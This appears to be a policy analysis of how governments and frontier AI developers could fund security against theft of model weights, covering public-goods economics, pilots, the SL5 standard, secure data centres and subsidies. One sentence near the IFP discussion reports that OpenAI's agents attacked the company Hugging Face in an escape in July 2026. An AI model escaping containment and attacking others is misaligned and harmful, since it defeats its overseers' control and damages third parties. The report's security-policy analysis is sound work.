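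Any number of companies can build tamper-resistant hardware from the same design. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked a tamper-proof module for storing model weights eighth among the field's most important priorities. If a government paid for the design and published it, no developer would have to pay to invent it again. Each would still have to buy its own modules, which are private goods because a module in one data centre can't protect another.

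One example of threat intelligence is a warning that a foreign agency is exploiting a particular flaw. Twenty companies can read the warning as easily as one, but the government decides who has clearance to see it. Each extra reader also makes it more likely that the foreign agency will hear of the warning and change its methods, so beyond some point sharing it more widely leaves the group worse off. Because the government has already paid to collect the intelligence, vetting is more likely than money to limit sharing.

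A patent requires the inventor to publish how a chip works but stops others from making it without permission, typically for 20 years. The inventor can recover the cost of the research by charging for licences, which weakens the case for a subsidy. But a developer unwilling to pay goes without the design, even though letting it use the design would cost nothing. For this reason, Nelson wanted the results of basic research to stay in the public domain, though he later acknowledged that some had been patented. The Federation of American Scientists suggests a patent pool, which would give companies access to many patents through a single agreement.

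The fifth case is a patch to software such as Linux, an operating system whose code anyone may read and use. A developer that publishes a fix protects every other user, including its rivals. It may still choose to publish, because keeping the fix private means redoing it each time the shared software changes. So a public good can sometimes get private funding without a subsidy.

*Pure and Impure Public Goods*, a chapter by the economist James Buchanan, calls the strict definition of a public good "highly restrictive". Much security knowledge falls short of it because someone chooses to keep the knowledge secret or patent it. The same design can start as a company secret, then become a club good, and later a public good. Security knowledge can therefore be a public good if whoever has it publishes it.

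### Five developers and one project

Suppose a research project costs $300 million and its published results would be worth $100 million to each of five developers. Together they would gain $500 million, so the project is worth doing. But no developer would pay for it alone, because it would spend $300 million to gain $100 million.

The table shows what happens if participants split the cost equally and everyone can use the results. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

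| Developers that pay | Cost to each payer | Net gain for each payer | Gain for each developer that stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60 | 40 | none stay out |
| 4 | 75 | 25 | 100 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 150 | −50 | 100 |

If all five developers pay, each gains $40 million. If one leaves the group, it gains $100 million, provided the other four keep paying. They would, since each still gains $25 million. If a second developer leaves, the remaining three gain nothing and have no reason to continue.

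Once exactly four developers have agreed to pay, each knows that the project will fail if it leaves, so it prefers to stay and gain $25 million. A group of four is therefore stable, and this isn't a prisoner's dilemma. But every developer would rather be the fifth, which benefits without paying.

If they can't agree on who that is, they may each take a chance. Let *q* be the probability that a developer joins, and assume that three developers won't go ahead for a gain of zero. A developer that joins gains 40 if the other four all join and 25 if exactly three of them do. A developer that stays out gains 100 if the other four all join. The two choices are equally good when

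40*q*⁴ + 25 × 4*q*³(1 − *q*) = 100*q*⁴

which gives *q* = 0.625. At least four of the five then join only about 38% of the time, and each developer's average gain is about $15 million instead of $40 million. Another possible outcome is that nobody joins, because a single volunteer can't rescue the project.

A contract could solve this without any subsidy. If each developer promises to pay $60 million only if all the others do, a developer that refuses gets nothing, so all five should sign. This works if everyone believes the others won't try again without a developer that refused. It also depends on the developers knowing what the results are worth to each other. A developer that values them at $100 million could claim they are worth only $50 million to it and ask for a discount.

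### Weakest links and best shots

The example treats security as something money simply buys. How much protection the world gets also depends on how the efforts of different developers combine. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, building on work by the economist Jack Hirshleifer, compares this to defending a city:

- In a total-effort case, the city has one wall and its strength depends on the work of all the builders added together.
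- In a weakest-link case, attackers climb over the lowest point of the wall, so only the smallest effort counts.
- In a best-shot case, the city has several walls and only the highest one matters.

In Varian's model, each party *i* chooses an effort *x*ᵢ to make its own payoff as large as possible:

*P*(*F*) × *v*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ*x*ᵢ

*F* is the sum of the parties' efforts, the smallest effort or the largest effort, and *P*(*F*) is the probability that the system holds. Party *i* gains *v*ᵢ if the system holds and pays *c*ᵢ for each unit of its own effort.

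In the total-effort and best-shot cases, the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost makes all the effort and the others free ride. That party does too little, because it ignores what the others gain. In the weakest-link case, the party with the lowest ratio sets the level of security for everyone, since no one gains by doing more than that party does.

Free riding is harder in a weakest-link case, because a builder who does less lowers the whole city's protection, including their own. Varian finds that if the parties are identical, they can reach the level that is best for the group without outside help. Frontier developers aren't identical, though, and *v*ᵢ covers only a developer's own losses, so even a level they all agree on could be too low for everyone else.

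**Preventing theft of near-frontier models resembles a weakest-link problem.** If several companies have models of similar ability, a thief who wants that ability can choose the easiest target. Suppose four developers each have a 5% chance of losing their weights to an attack and a fifth has a 50% chance. An attacker who targets only the fifth succeeds half the time, however much the other four improve. An attacker who tries all five gets at least one model 59% of the time, if the chances are independent. Halving the risk at each of the four safer developers reduces this to 55%, while halving it at the weakest reduces it to 39%.

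This implies that money for installing protection should go first to the least protected developer whose model is dangerous enough to matter. That developer may also have neglected its security the most, and paying it could teach others to wait for help. The comparison fails if the thief wants one particular model, or if an equally capable model is already free to download. It also doesn't fit sabotage, because a hospital that relies on one company's model gains nothing from another company's security.

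A weakest-link group can also get stuck at a low level of security, as in the assurance game, where no party gains by investing more unless the others do too. Varian shows that if the parties act in turn and can see what the others have done, they should reach the highest level that the least willing party would accept. Reliable evidence about rivals' security could therefore raise the baseline without any payments.

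**Research resembles a best-shot good.** If one team finds a cheap and reliable way to encrypt weights while a model is running, four inferior methods add little. Hirshleifer found that in best-shot cases it is generally efficient to rely only on the lowest-cost contributors. Research money should therefore go to the teams most likely to succeed, wherever they work, rather than being divided equally among developers.

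Nobody knows beforehand which team that is. Arrow recommended starting with a wide variety of studies and dropping the less promising ones as evidence comes in. If three independent approaches each have a 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one does is about 66%. Funding three teams isn't wasteful at that stage, although it may become so once one has a working design.

### When other companies' weaknesses undermine an investment

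A developer's protection may be worth less if others are careless. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) studies this problem using airlines that must decide whether to screen luggage for bombs. An airline's screening catches every dangerous bag checked in with that airline, but not bags that arrive from another airline.

In one example, an airline that doesn't screen has a 20% chance of a loss of 1,000 from its own bags. A second airline that doesn't screen adds a 10% chance of a loss from a transferred bag. Screening costs 185.

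| | Other airline screens | Other airline doesn't screen |
|---|---|---|
| **Expected cost if it screens** | 185 | 285 |
| **Expected cost if it doesn't** | 200 | 280 |

Each airline does better by matching the other's choice to screen or not, so both may skip screening and pay 280 each when they could have screened and paid 185 each. Screening is worth less to an airline when the other doesn't screen, because a second bomb makes the loss no worse. If a transferred bag might destroy the plane anyway, preventing a bomb in the airline's own luggage is worth 180 instead of 200.

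The effect is stronger when harm can spread to everyone. With ten airlines and the same probabilities, an airline would pay up to about 181 for screening if no other airline did. On a network of ten computers, where a virus on one machine can reach all the others, the formula gives a limit of about 77. As the network grows, the limit falls towards zero.

Frontier developers are most like the airlines when they share secrets or suppliers. If two companies rely on the same unpublished training method, one can guard it carefully and still lose its advantage when the other is hacked. A contractor with access to several developers can expose them all. The airline comparison fits weights less well than insights, because most weights sit on separate systems.

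A subsidy might need to reach only a few companies to get the rest to invest in security. In the ten-airline case, if three airlines screen, the other seven find it worthwhile to screen too, at a cost of 185. Heal and Kunreuther's *Interdependent Security: A General Model* shows that the smallest group able to tip the rest into investing is also the cheapest. The subsidy would have to go to the right companies, though, and tipping most of the industry wouldn't be enough if one company with weak security could still have an equivalent model stolen.

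### Could developers pay for the research themselves?

There are few frontier developers, so they might be able to reach an agreement. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that the airlines' trade association could require its members to screen bags and allow them to refuse bags from airlines outside the agreement. AI companies could similarly form a research consortium and deny its results to any company that didn't contribute. This would turn the research from a public good into a club good and remove the $100 million reward for staying out.

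That is a good answer for projects that pay for themselves within the industry, but it doesn't help with benefits to outsiders, who aren't part of the deal. Suppose the $300 million project is worth $50 million to each of the five developers and $200 million to everyone else. The total benefit is $450 million, so the project is still worth doing, but the developers would pay at most $250 million between them. A public contribution of slightly more than $50 million would make the deal worthwhile for them.

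A consortium may also leave out the companies whose security matters most. Large developers might see no reason to admit a newcomer, which could then become the easiest target. A government that helps pay for the consortium could insist on wider membership. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a consortium in which the government pays for staff and sets the direction, while companies contribute model access, computing credits and engineers.

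Another objection is that large cloud companies already capture much of the benefit of better security. Google, for example, builds frontier models and rents computers to many other businesses. If better security were worth $350 million to one of the five developers because that developer could sell it to cloud customers, it would pay the whole $300 million and the others could free ride. In Varian's best-shot case, too, one party provides the security and the others free ride.

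The objection is strongest for protections that ordinary customers want. Confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect data while a program uses it, ranked fourth on Gekker and colleagues' list of priorities. Banks and hospitals have their own reasons to buy it, so a general subsidy might pay for work that would have happened anyway. Fewer customers need an isolated network that can withstand a thousand-person state operation. A cloud company may also keep its best methods to itself or charge rivals heavily for them, which helps its profits but does little to raise the baseline.

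### Does publication help attackers more than defenders?

Publishing a defence lets every developer use it, but attackers can read it too. That matters mainly if the defence relies on secrecy.

Cryptographers have a rule, set out by Auguste Kerckhoffs in the nineteenth century, that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The American standards agency NIST applied this rule when it chose the encryption standard AES through an open competition in which outside experts tried to break the candidates. Publishing the design of a hardware lock built on the same rule should do little to weaken it, and reviewers may find flaws that its designers missed.

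Other measures work only because attackers don't know the details. A developer may plant fake weight files that raise an alarm when someone opens them, or have staff investigate when outgoing data exceeds a set limit. Publishing which files are fake, or what the limit is, would help attackers avoid detection. But the idea of using decoys can be public while each developer keeps its own decoys secret.

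Hidden measures can even protect companies that don't use them. Kunreuther and Heal point out that a burglar alarm with a sign outside sends burglars to the neighbours, whereas hidden alarms can make the whole neighbourhood less attractive to them. They cite research which found that buyers of LoJack, a concealed tracking device for cars, received less than 10% of its total benefit. Similarly, a thief who suspects that any developer may be using decoys has a reason to avoid all developers.

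Software patches are harder to judge. An attacker can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw and use it against anyone who hasn't installed the patch. If this now takes attackers only hours, a company that takes three weeks to update is in greater danger during those weeks. But withholding the patch would leave everyone exposed to attackers who had already found the flaw. A common compromise is to tell the software's maintainers privately and announce the flaw when a fix is ready. Hardware needs even more care because replacing a faulty chip across a data centre could take years, so it makes sense to publish and test a design before anyone installs it.

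Varian's paper includes a simple model of this contest. The attacker gives up if the defender's cost of effort, divided by what the defender has at stake, is lower than the same ratio for the attacker. Suppose a unit of effort costs the defender 4 and the attacker 3, and each has 10 at stake. The ratios are 0.4 and 0.3, so the attacker persists. If publication cuts the defender's cost to 2 and the attacker's to 2.5, the ratios become 0.2 and 0.25, and the attacker gives up even though its own cost also fell.

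A state that badly wants a model has much more at stake than a criminal gang and may keep trying when a gang would give up. It also has skilled researchers, so a published design probably teaches it less than it would teach a gang. There is little direct evidence on how these effects balance for frontier AI. The safest results to publish are designs that hold up when attackers understand them, along with their costs and test results. Flaws that nobody has fixed yet are better shared only among the few people who can fix them. Restricting more than that would keep useful findings from developers outside the group, and a thief may target one of those developers.

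## How shared pilots and published results could lower costs

A pilot deploys a security measure on a small scale to learn whether it works and what it costs. If the first company to try a measure shares what it learned, others can skip part of the work. How much they save depends on how much of that knowledge can be conveyed in a report.

### What a pilot produces

A developer can limit how fast data leaves the servers that hold a model's weights. If the weights fill 2 terabytes and the developer wants a theft to take at least a year, the limit would have to be at most about 63 kilobytes a second. A 750-word answer takes up about 4.5 kilobytes, so the servers could send about 14 answers a second, or 1.2 million a day. That might be plenty for the company's own researchers but far too little for a popular chatbot. A thief who compressed the weights to a quarter of their size would also need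 only three months.

A pilot shows whether such a limit works in practice. The security team might log everything that leaves one group of servers for a few weeks, then switch on the limit and have testers try to smuggle out a dummy file. Researchers would keep working during the test, and the team would count the jobs that the limit stopped or slowed. Some of the problems would probably be mundane, such as a forgotten nightly backup. The team would fix these, adjust the limit and test again.

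By the end the developer would have six things, some of which fit into a report better than others.

| What the pilot produces | What a report can pass on | What takes people or contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that the measure works | The attacks that testers tried, and the results | Testers skilled enough to repeat them elsewhere |
| Effect on researchers' productivity | Jobs blocked and hours lost | Experience of rearranging a team's work |
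| Cost | An itemised bill | Very little |
| A tested design | Drawings, settings and code | The reasons for choices that nobody wrote down |
| Trained staff | A manual | The staff themselves, who can visit or change jobs |
| Suppliers with an order | A specification and a list of suppliers | The supplier's production line and experience |

Suppliers can lower costs for later buyers even if the first developer publishes nothing. If a manufacturer spends $10 million designing a secure cabinet and $1 million building each one, the average cost per cabinet is $2 million if it makes ten and $1.2 million if it makes fifty.

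The effect on productivity is probably the hardest result to measure, and it may matter most. Thiergart argues that the extreme compartmentalisation usual in American government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity by a prohibitive amount, and that official security clearances take too long for the industry. Both claims are plausible, but they are one expert's judgement. A developer could test the first by compartmentalising the work of one of two similar teams for three months and comparing how long each team takes to get from an idea to a finished experiment. The developer shouldn't ask for volunteers, because they may mind the rules less than their colleagues would.

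Some of the design work also needs subject experts. In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (2026) described using a method from safety engineering to plan an AI data centre that could withstand a state attacker. They started from the losses to avoid, removed every unnecessary step and feature, then worked out what each remaining part must never do. They found that they needed subject experts to refine a general design accurately. Another company could read the finished plan, but it might need similar experts to adapt it.

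### One adopter and four followers

In this invented example, the first company to adopt a measure spends $100 million, including $60 million to find out what works. It then publishes a report that saves each of four companies that adopt the measure later $40 million.

| | Finding out what works | Installing it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First adopter | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Follower without the report | 60 | 40 | 100 |
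| Follower with the report | 20 | 40 | 60 |

Without the report, the five companies would spend $500 million. With it, they spend $340 million. The first adopter, which publishes the report, receives none of the $160 million saving. If the report costs $2 million to write and check for secrets, publishing leaves that company $2 million worse off. Each company would also rather wait for another to go first, which is a form of free riding.

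Each follower still spends $20 million learning what a report can't cover. If the first adopter lent engineers to each follower and this cut the $20 million to $5 million, it would save another $60 million in total, minus the cost of the engineers' time.

In the example above, all four followers would have adopted the measure anyway. Suppose it is worth only $80 million to each of them. Without the report, none would pay $100 million for it, so the industry would spend $100 million and have one protected company. With the report, all four pay $60 million and total spending rises to $340 million. The followers gain $20 million each, or $80 million together, which is half the earlier saving. But five companies now have the protection instead of one, and outsiders are safer too. This second case matters more for raising the baseline.

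A failed pilot can be worth even more to others. If the first adopter spends $60 million and finds that the measure doesn't work, a candid report could save each follower up to $60 million, or up to $240 million in all, if they would all have tried the same measure. But companies have little reason to publish their failures, since doing so may embarrass them and could point attackers to a weakness. Published results will therefore tend to make security measures look easier than they are.

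### The SL5 standard

The most detailed shared design for the top security level is the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft that the Security Level 5 Task Force released in March 2026 after nine months of workshops and research. The task force thanks the security chief of OpenAI and a deputy security chief of Anthropic, among others, for their help, but notes that this doesn't mean they endorse the text. The standard therefore draws on what experienced people expect to work. A pilot would add evidence of what happens when someone tries to implement it.

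The standard is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that the American standards agency maintains. Many of the controls have blanks for each organisation to fill in. For example, one control restricts who may enter a facility without an escort, but the organisation chooses the qualification. The overlay specifies that only staff in the highest of five vetting tiers may enter unescorted, and that two authorised people must be present at all times. Another control calls for a variety of technologies, and the overlay specifies encryption devices from at least two suppliers on every link between sites. This format saves work for a company that already follows the catalogue, because it can see what it would have to change without reading a new rulebook.

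The design centres on "weight enclaves", isolated groups of machines that alone have direct access to the most sensitive models. Only tested and signed code may run inside them, and researchers can't write and run code there interactively. They experiment on a wider network, which also has no connection to the outside world. Each enclave has to fit in a single building. Anything too large for its outgoing data limit must travel to another site on encrypted disks, which could make it impossible to train one model across several sites. The draft suggests, as speculation, that some kinds of training might still work if sites exchanged updates by disk once a day.

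This first version covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. It leaves most of the controls in existing high-security standards to later editions, along with measures aimed specifically at a misaligned model. It doesn't set a number for the outgoing data limit because the right limit depends on the size of the model and the threat.

Pilots could settle some of the task force's open questions. A developer could learn within months whether its researchers can work with a weight enclave, or what limit on outgoing data they can work under. The task force also doesn't know whether a private company can vet staff well enough without government help, but a small trial wouldn't reveal much about that, because spies are rare and the most skilled ones go undetected. Nor would a pilot settle how to reliably detect malicious training data, which the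 task force calls an unsolved research problem.

Chips may cause the longest delays. The standard notes that the protections on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips partly depend on a secure main processor, and that commercial products aren't designed to resist physical attacks. New security features take years to develop, so the task force tells developers to approach chipmakers while a design can still be changed. A specification supported by five developers would probably influence a chipmaker more than a request from one.

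The task force plans to produce working prototypes as well as documents, according to the Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts it. The prototypes would include security measures for whole clusters of machines.

### Small data centres as prototypes

Nevo proposes that the American defence or energy department fund, direct or build small secure data centres that run trained models but don't train new ones. Engineers could test individual SL5 components there, train staff and solve design problems before anyone builds a full-scale version, which Nevo expects to cost tens of billions of dollars. The small sites could also do sensitive work for the government. If a developer discovered only after training that a model was too dangerous to keep in an ordinary data centre, it could move the weights to one of the small sites.

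RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a design for an SL5 facility. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts and connects them with data diodes, which physically allow information to flow in only one direction. Engineers would use formal methods on the most critical components, proving mathematically that each does only what its specification allows. RAND claims that such a facility could be built today with proven technologies, and it calls for detailed designs and prototypes.

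In 2024, RAND judged SL5 impossible for the time being. The limits of the new design help reconcile the two views. It has little connectivity, software that doesn't change and tight restrictions on who can enter. The plan Comer and Young presented makes similar trade-offs. Its data centre has no network and almost nobody on site, and its work can be delayed or interrupted. That could suit a government office that needs answers from one model, but a developer couldn't run its whole business this way.

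It also limits what anyone can learn from such a prototype. Researchers don't develop models in a building with fixed software and almost no staff, so the prototype would provide little evidence about how SL5 affects their productivity. It would provide more evidence about construction, suppliers, equipment and running costs. To learn how SL5 affects research work, a developer would need a separate pilot with one of its own teams.

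IFP, an American think tank, reports RAND's estimates that a secure data centre of this kind would cost $37–50 million for a proof of concept and $277–345 million for an enterprise-scale version. On these figures, a government that would otherwise build the larger version straight away would save money on average by starting with the proof of concept, if there is more than about an 11–18% chance that it reveals a flaw that would have made the larger building useless. A risk that large seems plausible for a design that nobody has built before. The proof of concept could also reveal smaller flaws, which are cheaper to fix before the larger version is built.

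According to IFP, developers could also test unreleased models in the prototype, with less risk of an escape like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

These proposals aren't independent. Nevo co-wrote RAND's original report on model weights and published the pilot proposal through IFP, and IFP takes its cost estimates from RAND. The estimates are also for facilities that haven't been built yet, and first-of-a-kind buildings often cost more than planned.

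### Published measures and measured costs

Developers have published some of their own security work. When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it said it was using more than 100 security controls, such as requiring two people to approve access to the weights. It described many of these as established practice at other careful organisations, but said its "preliminary" limits on outgoing data were more specific to protecting weights. In the accompanying report, it said its first implementation would almost certainly have faults to find and fix.

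Such an announcement shows other developers that a serious competitor considers the measure practical, which may be enough to start a discussion with their own management. But it probably saves them much less than the $40 million in the example. To save that much, they would want the details that take the longest to discover: where the company set the limit, which jobs the limit broke, how many hours the repairs took, and whether testers still got data out.

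Anthropic has explored the design of confidential inference in more depth, and explains that it can help protect both model weights and customers' data. Ordinarily, a server has to decrypt the weights and a customer's question before it can work on them, so someone who controls the server may be able to read both. With confidential inference, the data stay encrypted until they reach a protected area of the hardware. The system releases the decryption key only after attestation, a cryptographic proof that the machine is genuine and running the approved software.

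The white paper by Pattern Labs (now Irregular, a security testing firm) and Anthropic treats protecting data and protecting the model as separate problems. Irregular says the paper expands on RAND's brief advice to use confidential computing at SL4 and SL5. Any developer can use the paper without hiring Irregular, although the firm may also gain customers from it.

At least one paper has measured how much confidential inference slows a model down. *OpenPcc* (2026) tested an open-source system for it on Intel and NVIDIA hardware with Llama-3 8B, a small language model. The software added a single-digit percentage to the time the graphics chip needed to process a request. The paper measured the slowdown from the protected hardware separately, so the total slowdown is larger.

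For a frontier developer that spends $2 billion a year on running models, even a 5% increase costs $100 million a year, as much as the whole first adoption in the example. A result for a small model may not hold for a large one, though. NVIDIA, which sells the hardware, says that encryption slows small units of work proportionally more than large ones, which could make the percentage lower for a frontier model. But Llama-3 8B fits on one chip, while a frontier model runs across many, and encrypting the traffic between them adds overhead. Someone has to measure the total overhead on a frontier model, and because *OpenPcc* is open source, a developer with the right hardware could start from its code.

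### How pilots inform regulators

Before requiring a security measure, a regulator has to know that companies can buy it, that it works and roughly what it costs. It also needs a way to check compliance. Attestation might help, since an inspector could request proof from a server that its protections are on. A pilot would show whether such checks work on real systems or produce constant false alarms.

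In the United States, this knowledge can reach the government through NIST. The agenda for a NIST workshop on data centre security (NIST, 2026) lists a presentation by the Security Level 5 Task Force on its overlay, a talk by a RAND researcher on SL3, and talks by engineers from Amazon's cloud business, Cisco and other companies on their own approaches. In *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft published in July 2026, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) compare AI data centres with scientific supercomputers and look for gaps in their security. They intend the draft as groundwork for voluntary guidelines for companies. It covers only the computing environment, so it omits many of the subjects that dominate the SL5 standard. A separate initiative will cover buildings, power and cooling, staff and suppliers.

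The proposals also start from different levels of protection. In a draft outline for another set of AI controls, NIST (2026) assumes that a system needs the agency's moderate baseline. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, recommends starting from the high baseline for AI data centres, and the SL5 overlay will eventually build on rules for classified military systems. All three use the same catalogue of controls, though, so a company can compare them item by item. A pilot report that used the catalogue's numbering would be useful to readers of all three.

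Pilot results need to arrive early enough to influence how data centres are built. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* argues that including security features from the outset is simpler and cheaper, and sometimes necessary. Companies are building data centres quickly, and a report on better shielding is of little use once a building's walls are up. A regulator could use early pilot results to ask for inexpensive preparations, such as space for a second security barrier, before it knows whether the full measure is worthwhile.

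A developer may worry that if it publishes results showing that a security measure worked at low cost, regulators will require the measure. The requirement could help a developer that has already paid for the measure, because its rivals would have to catch up, but a developer that is behind would prefer that nobody published. Regulators should also be careful about generalising from the richest developers, since a measure that Google can adopt easily may be a heavy burden for a newcomer.

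Publishing costs could influence developers even without a regulator. Anthropic has promised to try to match a competitor's much better safeguard if the cost is similar, but it can judge that only if it knows roughly what the competitor paid.

### What companies share with one another

Gekker and colleagues consulted experts, who ranked information sharing second among the field's priorities for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. They ranked an open library of trusted security tools, guidance and teaching material first for cost-effectiveness. Such a library could hold pilot reports, whereas most existing arrangements between companies share information about threats.

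Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, have agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying model capabilities. Banks, electricity companies and other industries have long had information-sharing centres, where members report attacks and receive warnings, often without learning which company was the victim. A developer can use a warning about spies posing as recruiters immediately, but it doesn't help them work out what an isolated network costs or how to get researchers to accept one. A pilot report would be valuable for its security budgets, detailed designs and full accounts of failures, which companies don't normally give competitors.

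Some of this reluctance is justified, since details can help attackers. Governments are also reluctant to share. Nevo notes that the United States has kept some of its technology against hardware tampering from companies because it is sensitive. A developer could publish a design and its costs but show the detailed test results only to vetted engineers at other companies, though companies without access to those results would save less.

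Competition law is another reason for caution, because rivals that exchange information about costs, customers or release dates may be able to use it to keep prices up or slow down together. IFP wants American competition authorities to issue guidance protecting the sharing of threat intelligence, building on similar guidance for cybersecurity from 2014, and wants Congress to write the protection into law. That protection may not cover a pilot report, which contains costs and designs as well as threats. Publishing the report with past costs and no future plans should be less risky than exchanging figures privately. An agreement to delay releasing models until everyone has installed the measure would raise much harder legal questions.

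### When results don't carry over

A design may fit only the company that tested it. Google builds many of its own AI chips, while other developers rely mainly on NVIDIA's. Some developers own their data centres and others rent them, so they can't all change the same parts of a building or a server. In the five-company example, suppose two of the followers use different chips and the report saves each of them $10 million instead of $40 million. The five companies then spend $400 million in total, and the combined saving falls from $160 million to $100 million.

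A pilot that includes two companies with different systems would cost more, but other companies would learn more from it. The pilot's report could also separate the findings that depend on the hardware from those that don't. Advice on persuading researchers to give up local copies of the weights should be useful anywhere, while settings for a particular chip will help only the companies that use it.

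Results also go out of date at different speeds. A shielded room can stay useful for decades, but a measurement of encryption overhead may be outdated when the next chip arrives. Evidence that testers couldn't break in may go out of date fastest, because a new attack technique can defeat a measure that passed every test a year earlier. Followers would get more lasting value from the test method and its code than from the result alone, because they could repeat the test on their own machines.

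Waiting for a perfect report is risky for the same reason. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* aims to give developers the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, with the ability to switch it on within six months. If a pilot takes 18 months and lawyers and security reviewers take another year to approve its report, a developer that started in late 2026 would publish in the spring of 2029, after the others had ordered their chips and buildings. Short interim reports would contain more mistakes, but they could reach the other developers while they could still change their plans.

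## What a government subsidy could pay for

A government could subsidize security in several ways, each suited to a different reason for underspending. It could cover part of the cost when a developer runs the first pilot of a security measure, since rivals can later use the lessons that developer paid for. It could also fund the research behind the measure, help developers install it, or put up a building that no single company would pay for.

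| Form | What it buys | Who receives it | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research grant | An attempt to solve a problem | Universities, research groups, companies | Rivals can use the results for free |
| Prize | A working result | Whichever team succeeds | The same, when nobody knows which team is best |
| Advance purchase commitment | The first units of a product that doesn't exist yet | Suppliers | Too few customers to justify designing it |
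| Tax credit | A share of a developer's security spending | Developers | Harm to outsiders |
| Contract that requires a verified security level | AI services from a developer that has passed an inspection | Developers | Harm to outsiders, and competition |
| Government-owned facility | A secure data centre | Builders, with developers as users | A step too large for one company |
| Help in kind | Intelligence, testing, staff vetting, technology | Developers and their suppliers | Things no company can buy |

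### Grants and prizes

A research grant pays for an attempt, whether or not it succeeds. The Federation of American Scientists wants the US National Science Foundation to make small, quick grants through two existing programmes, which would need no new law. It reports that more than 10% of the projects in an earlier programme of this kind led to transformative results. It also proposes a fellowship for young researchers and temporary grant managers, at about $40 million a year including the grants they would award. A pilot could start at $5–10 million. Agencies could fund the whole plan by redirecting 5–10% of their existing AI research money.

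A grant's terms also affect who can use the results. The Federation proposes a research consortium, led by NSF with DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, in which companies would keep full commercial rights to the results and get early access to them. Those terms give companies a good reason to join, but they could also turn publicly funded research into a club good, because a developer outside the consortium might have to wait for a design or pay a rival for it. A government that wants to raise the baseline could require that all frontier developers be allowed to use the results for free.

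Some of the research a subsidy could pay for is suitable for publication. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that DARPA and IARPA, the US defence and intelligence research agencies, fund work on secure APIs, the interfaces through which customers' software sends questions to a model. It expects this work to produce open-source designs that would make higher security levels achievable.

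A government pays a prize only if a team succeeds. Suppose three teams could each spend $20 million on a problem, and each has an independent 30% chance of solving it. Grants to all three would cost $60 million, and at least one team would succeed about 66% of the time. If the government instead offered a prize and chose at random among successful teams, each team would have about a 22% chance of winning, so the prize would have to be about $91 million to attract all three. The government would pay it about 66% of the time, so the average cost would be $60 million, the same as for grants.

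The prize saves no money on average. It moves the risk of failure from taxpayers to the teams, and a university laboratory may not have $20 million to risk. Cautious teams would also want a prize of more than $91 million. But the government doesn't have to work out beforehand which teams are good.

The Federation suggests advance purchase commitments for products with a clear specification, such as a secure environment for a whole cluster of training chips. The government promises to buy a certain quantity at a certain price if somebody makes the product. In the previous section's example of a secure cabinet, the manufacturer had to spend $10 million on design and $1 million on each unit. A promise to buy ten at $2 million each would cover those costs before any developer had placed an order.

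### Tax credits and purchase commitments

A tax credit lowers the price of protection that a developer can already buy. In the worked example based on Gordon and Loeb's model, a developer spent $50 million on security, although $250 million would have been best for society. The table shows what happens if the government repays part of that spending. Amounts are in millions of dollars, and the last column adds security spending, whoever pays for it, to everyone's expected losses from a breach.

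| Share repaid | Developer's security budget | Cost to the government | Total cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0 | 950 |
| 50% | 91 | 46 | 728 |
| 89% | 250 | 222 | 550 |

A 50% credit achieves more than half of the possible improvement for about a fifth of the public money. But only about 45% of the subsidised spending is additional, and the government also repays half of the $50 million that the developer would have spent anyway, so it pays more than a dollar for each extra dollar spent on security.

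Repaying only what the developer spends above $50 million would cut the government's cost in the last row from $222 million to $178 million. To do that, the government would need to know what the developer would have spent without help, which the developer has a reason to understate. Developers may also relabel ordinary computing costs as security. A company without taxable profits gets nothing from the credit unless the government pays it out in cash.

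Unlike tax credits, which reward spending, a purchase commitment can reward the result if the government buys AI services only from developers that have reached a verified security level. Gekker and colleagues recommend both tax credits and purchase commitments. In the earlier example, a developer refused a $200 million security package because it would cut its own expected losses by only $67 million. It would accept if the package also qualified it for a government contract that brought in more than $133 million in profit. Such a contract also lets the more careful company gain business from its rivals instead of losing it.

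The inspection would have to cover every copy of the weights. Otherwise a developer could protect the copy for its government customers well and keep another on a weaker commercial server, which a thief would target instead. Gekker and colleagues cite a proposal in the US defence bill for 2026 as an example of how legislation could set security requirements for AI companies that contract with the Defense Department. The requirements would cover insider threats, suppliers and the workforce. They also say the field still has to develop protocols for auditing AI companies, so a government can't yet rely on an agreed test.

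### Help in kind

*Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington must treat the security of frontier developers as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. Help in kind is the form of subsidy that best fits this view. Little of it would replace something developers already pay for, and some of it, such as a foreign intelligence service's target list, they couldn't buy at any price.

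Threat intelligence is the simplest example. CSET accepts that some of it is too sensitive to share, because it would reveal how an agency obtained it. But agencies could still pass on what they have learned from running their own secure facilities. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a 2025 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, points to precedents in other industries. The American government gives classified threat briefings to operators of critical infrastructure, and the Energy Department runs a programme that shares information about cyber risks with electricity companies. The piece calls for the president to designate AI and advanced computing as a critical infrastructure sector, with one agency responsible for helping developers.

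Government hackers could also test a developer's defences. A commercial testing firm can imitate a criminal gang fairly well, but it lacks a state's tools and intelligence. The best of those tools exploit flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about. If an agency used one in a test, the developer would learn of the flaw and want it fixed, and the agency could lose a tool it might have wanted for spying. Agencies may therefore hold back their best attacks, so a developer could pass the test and still be vulnerable to a state that uses everything it has.

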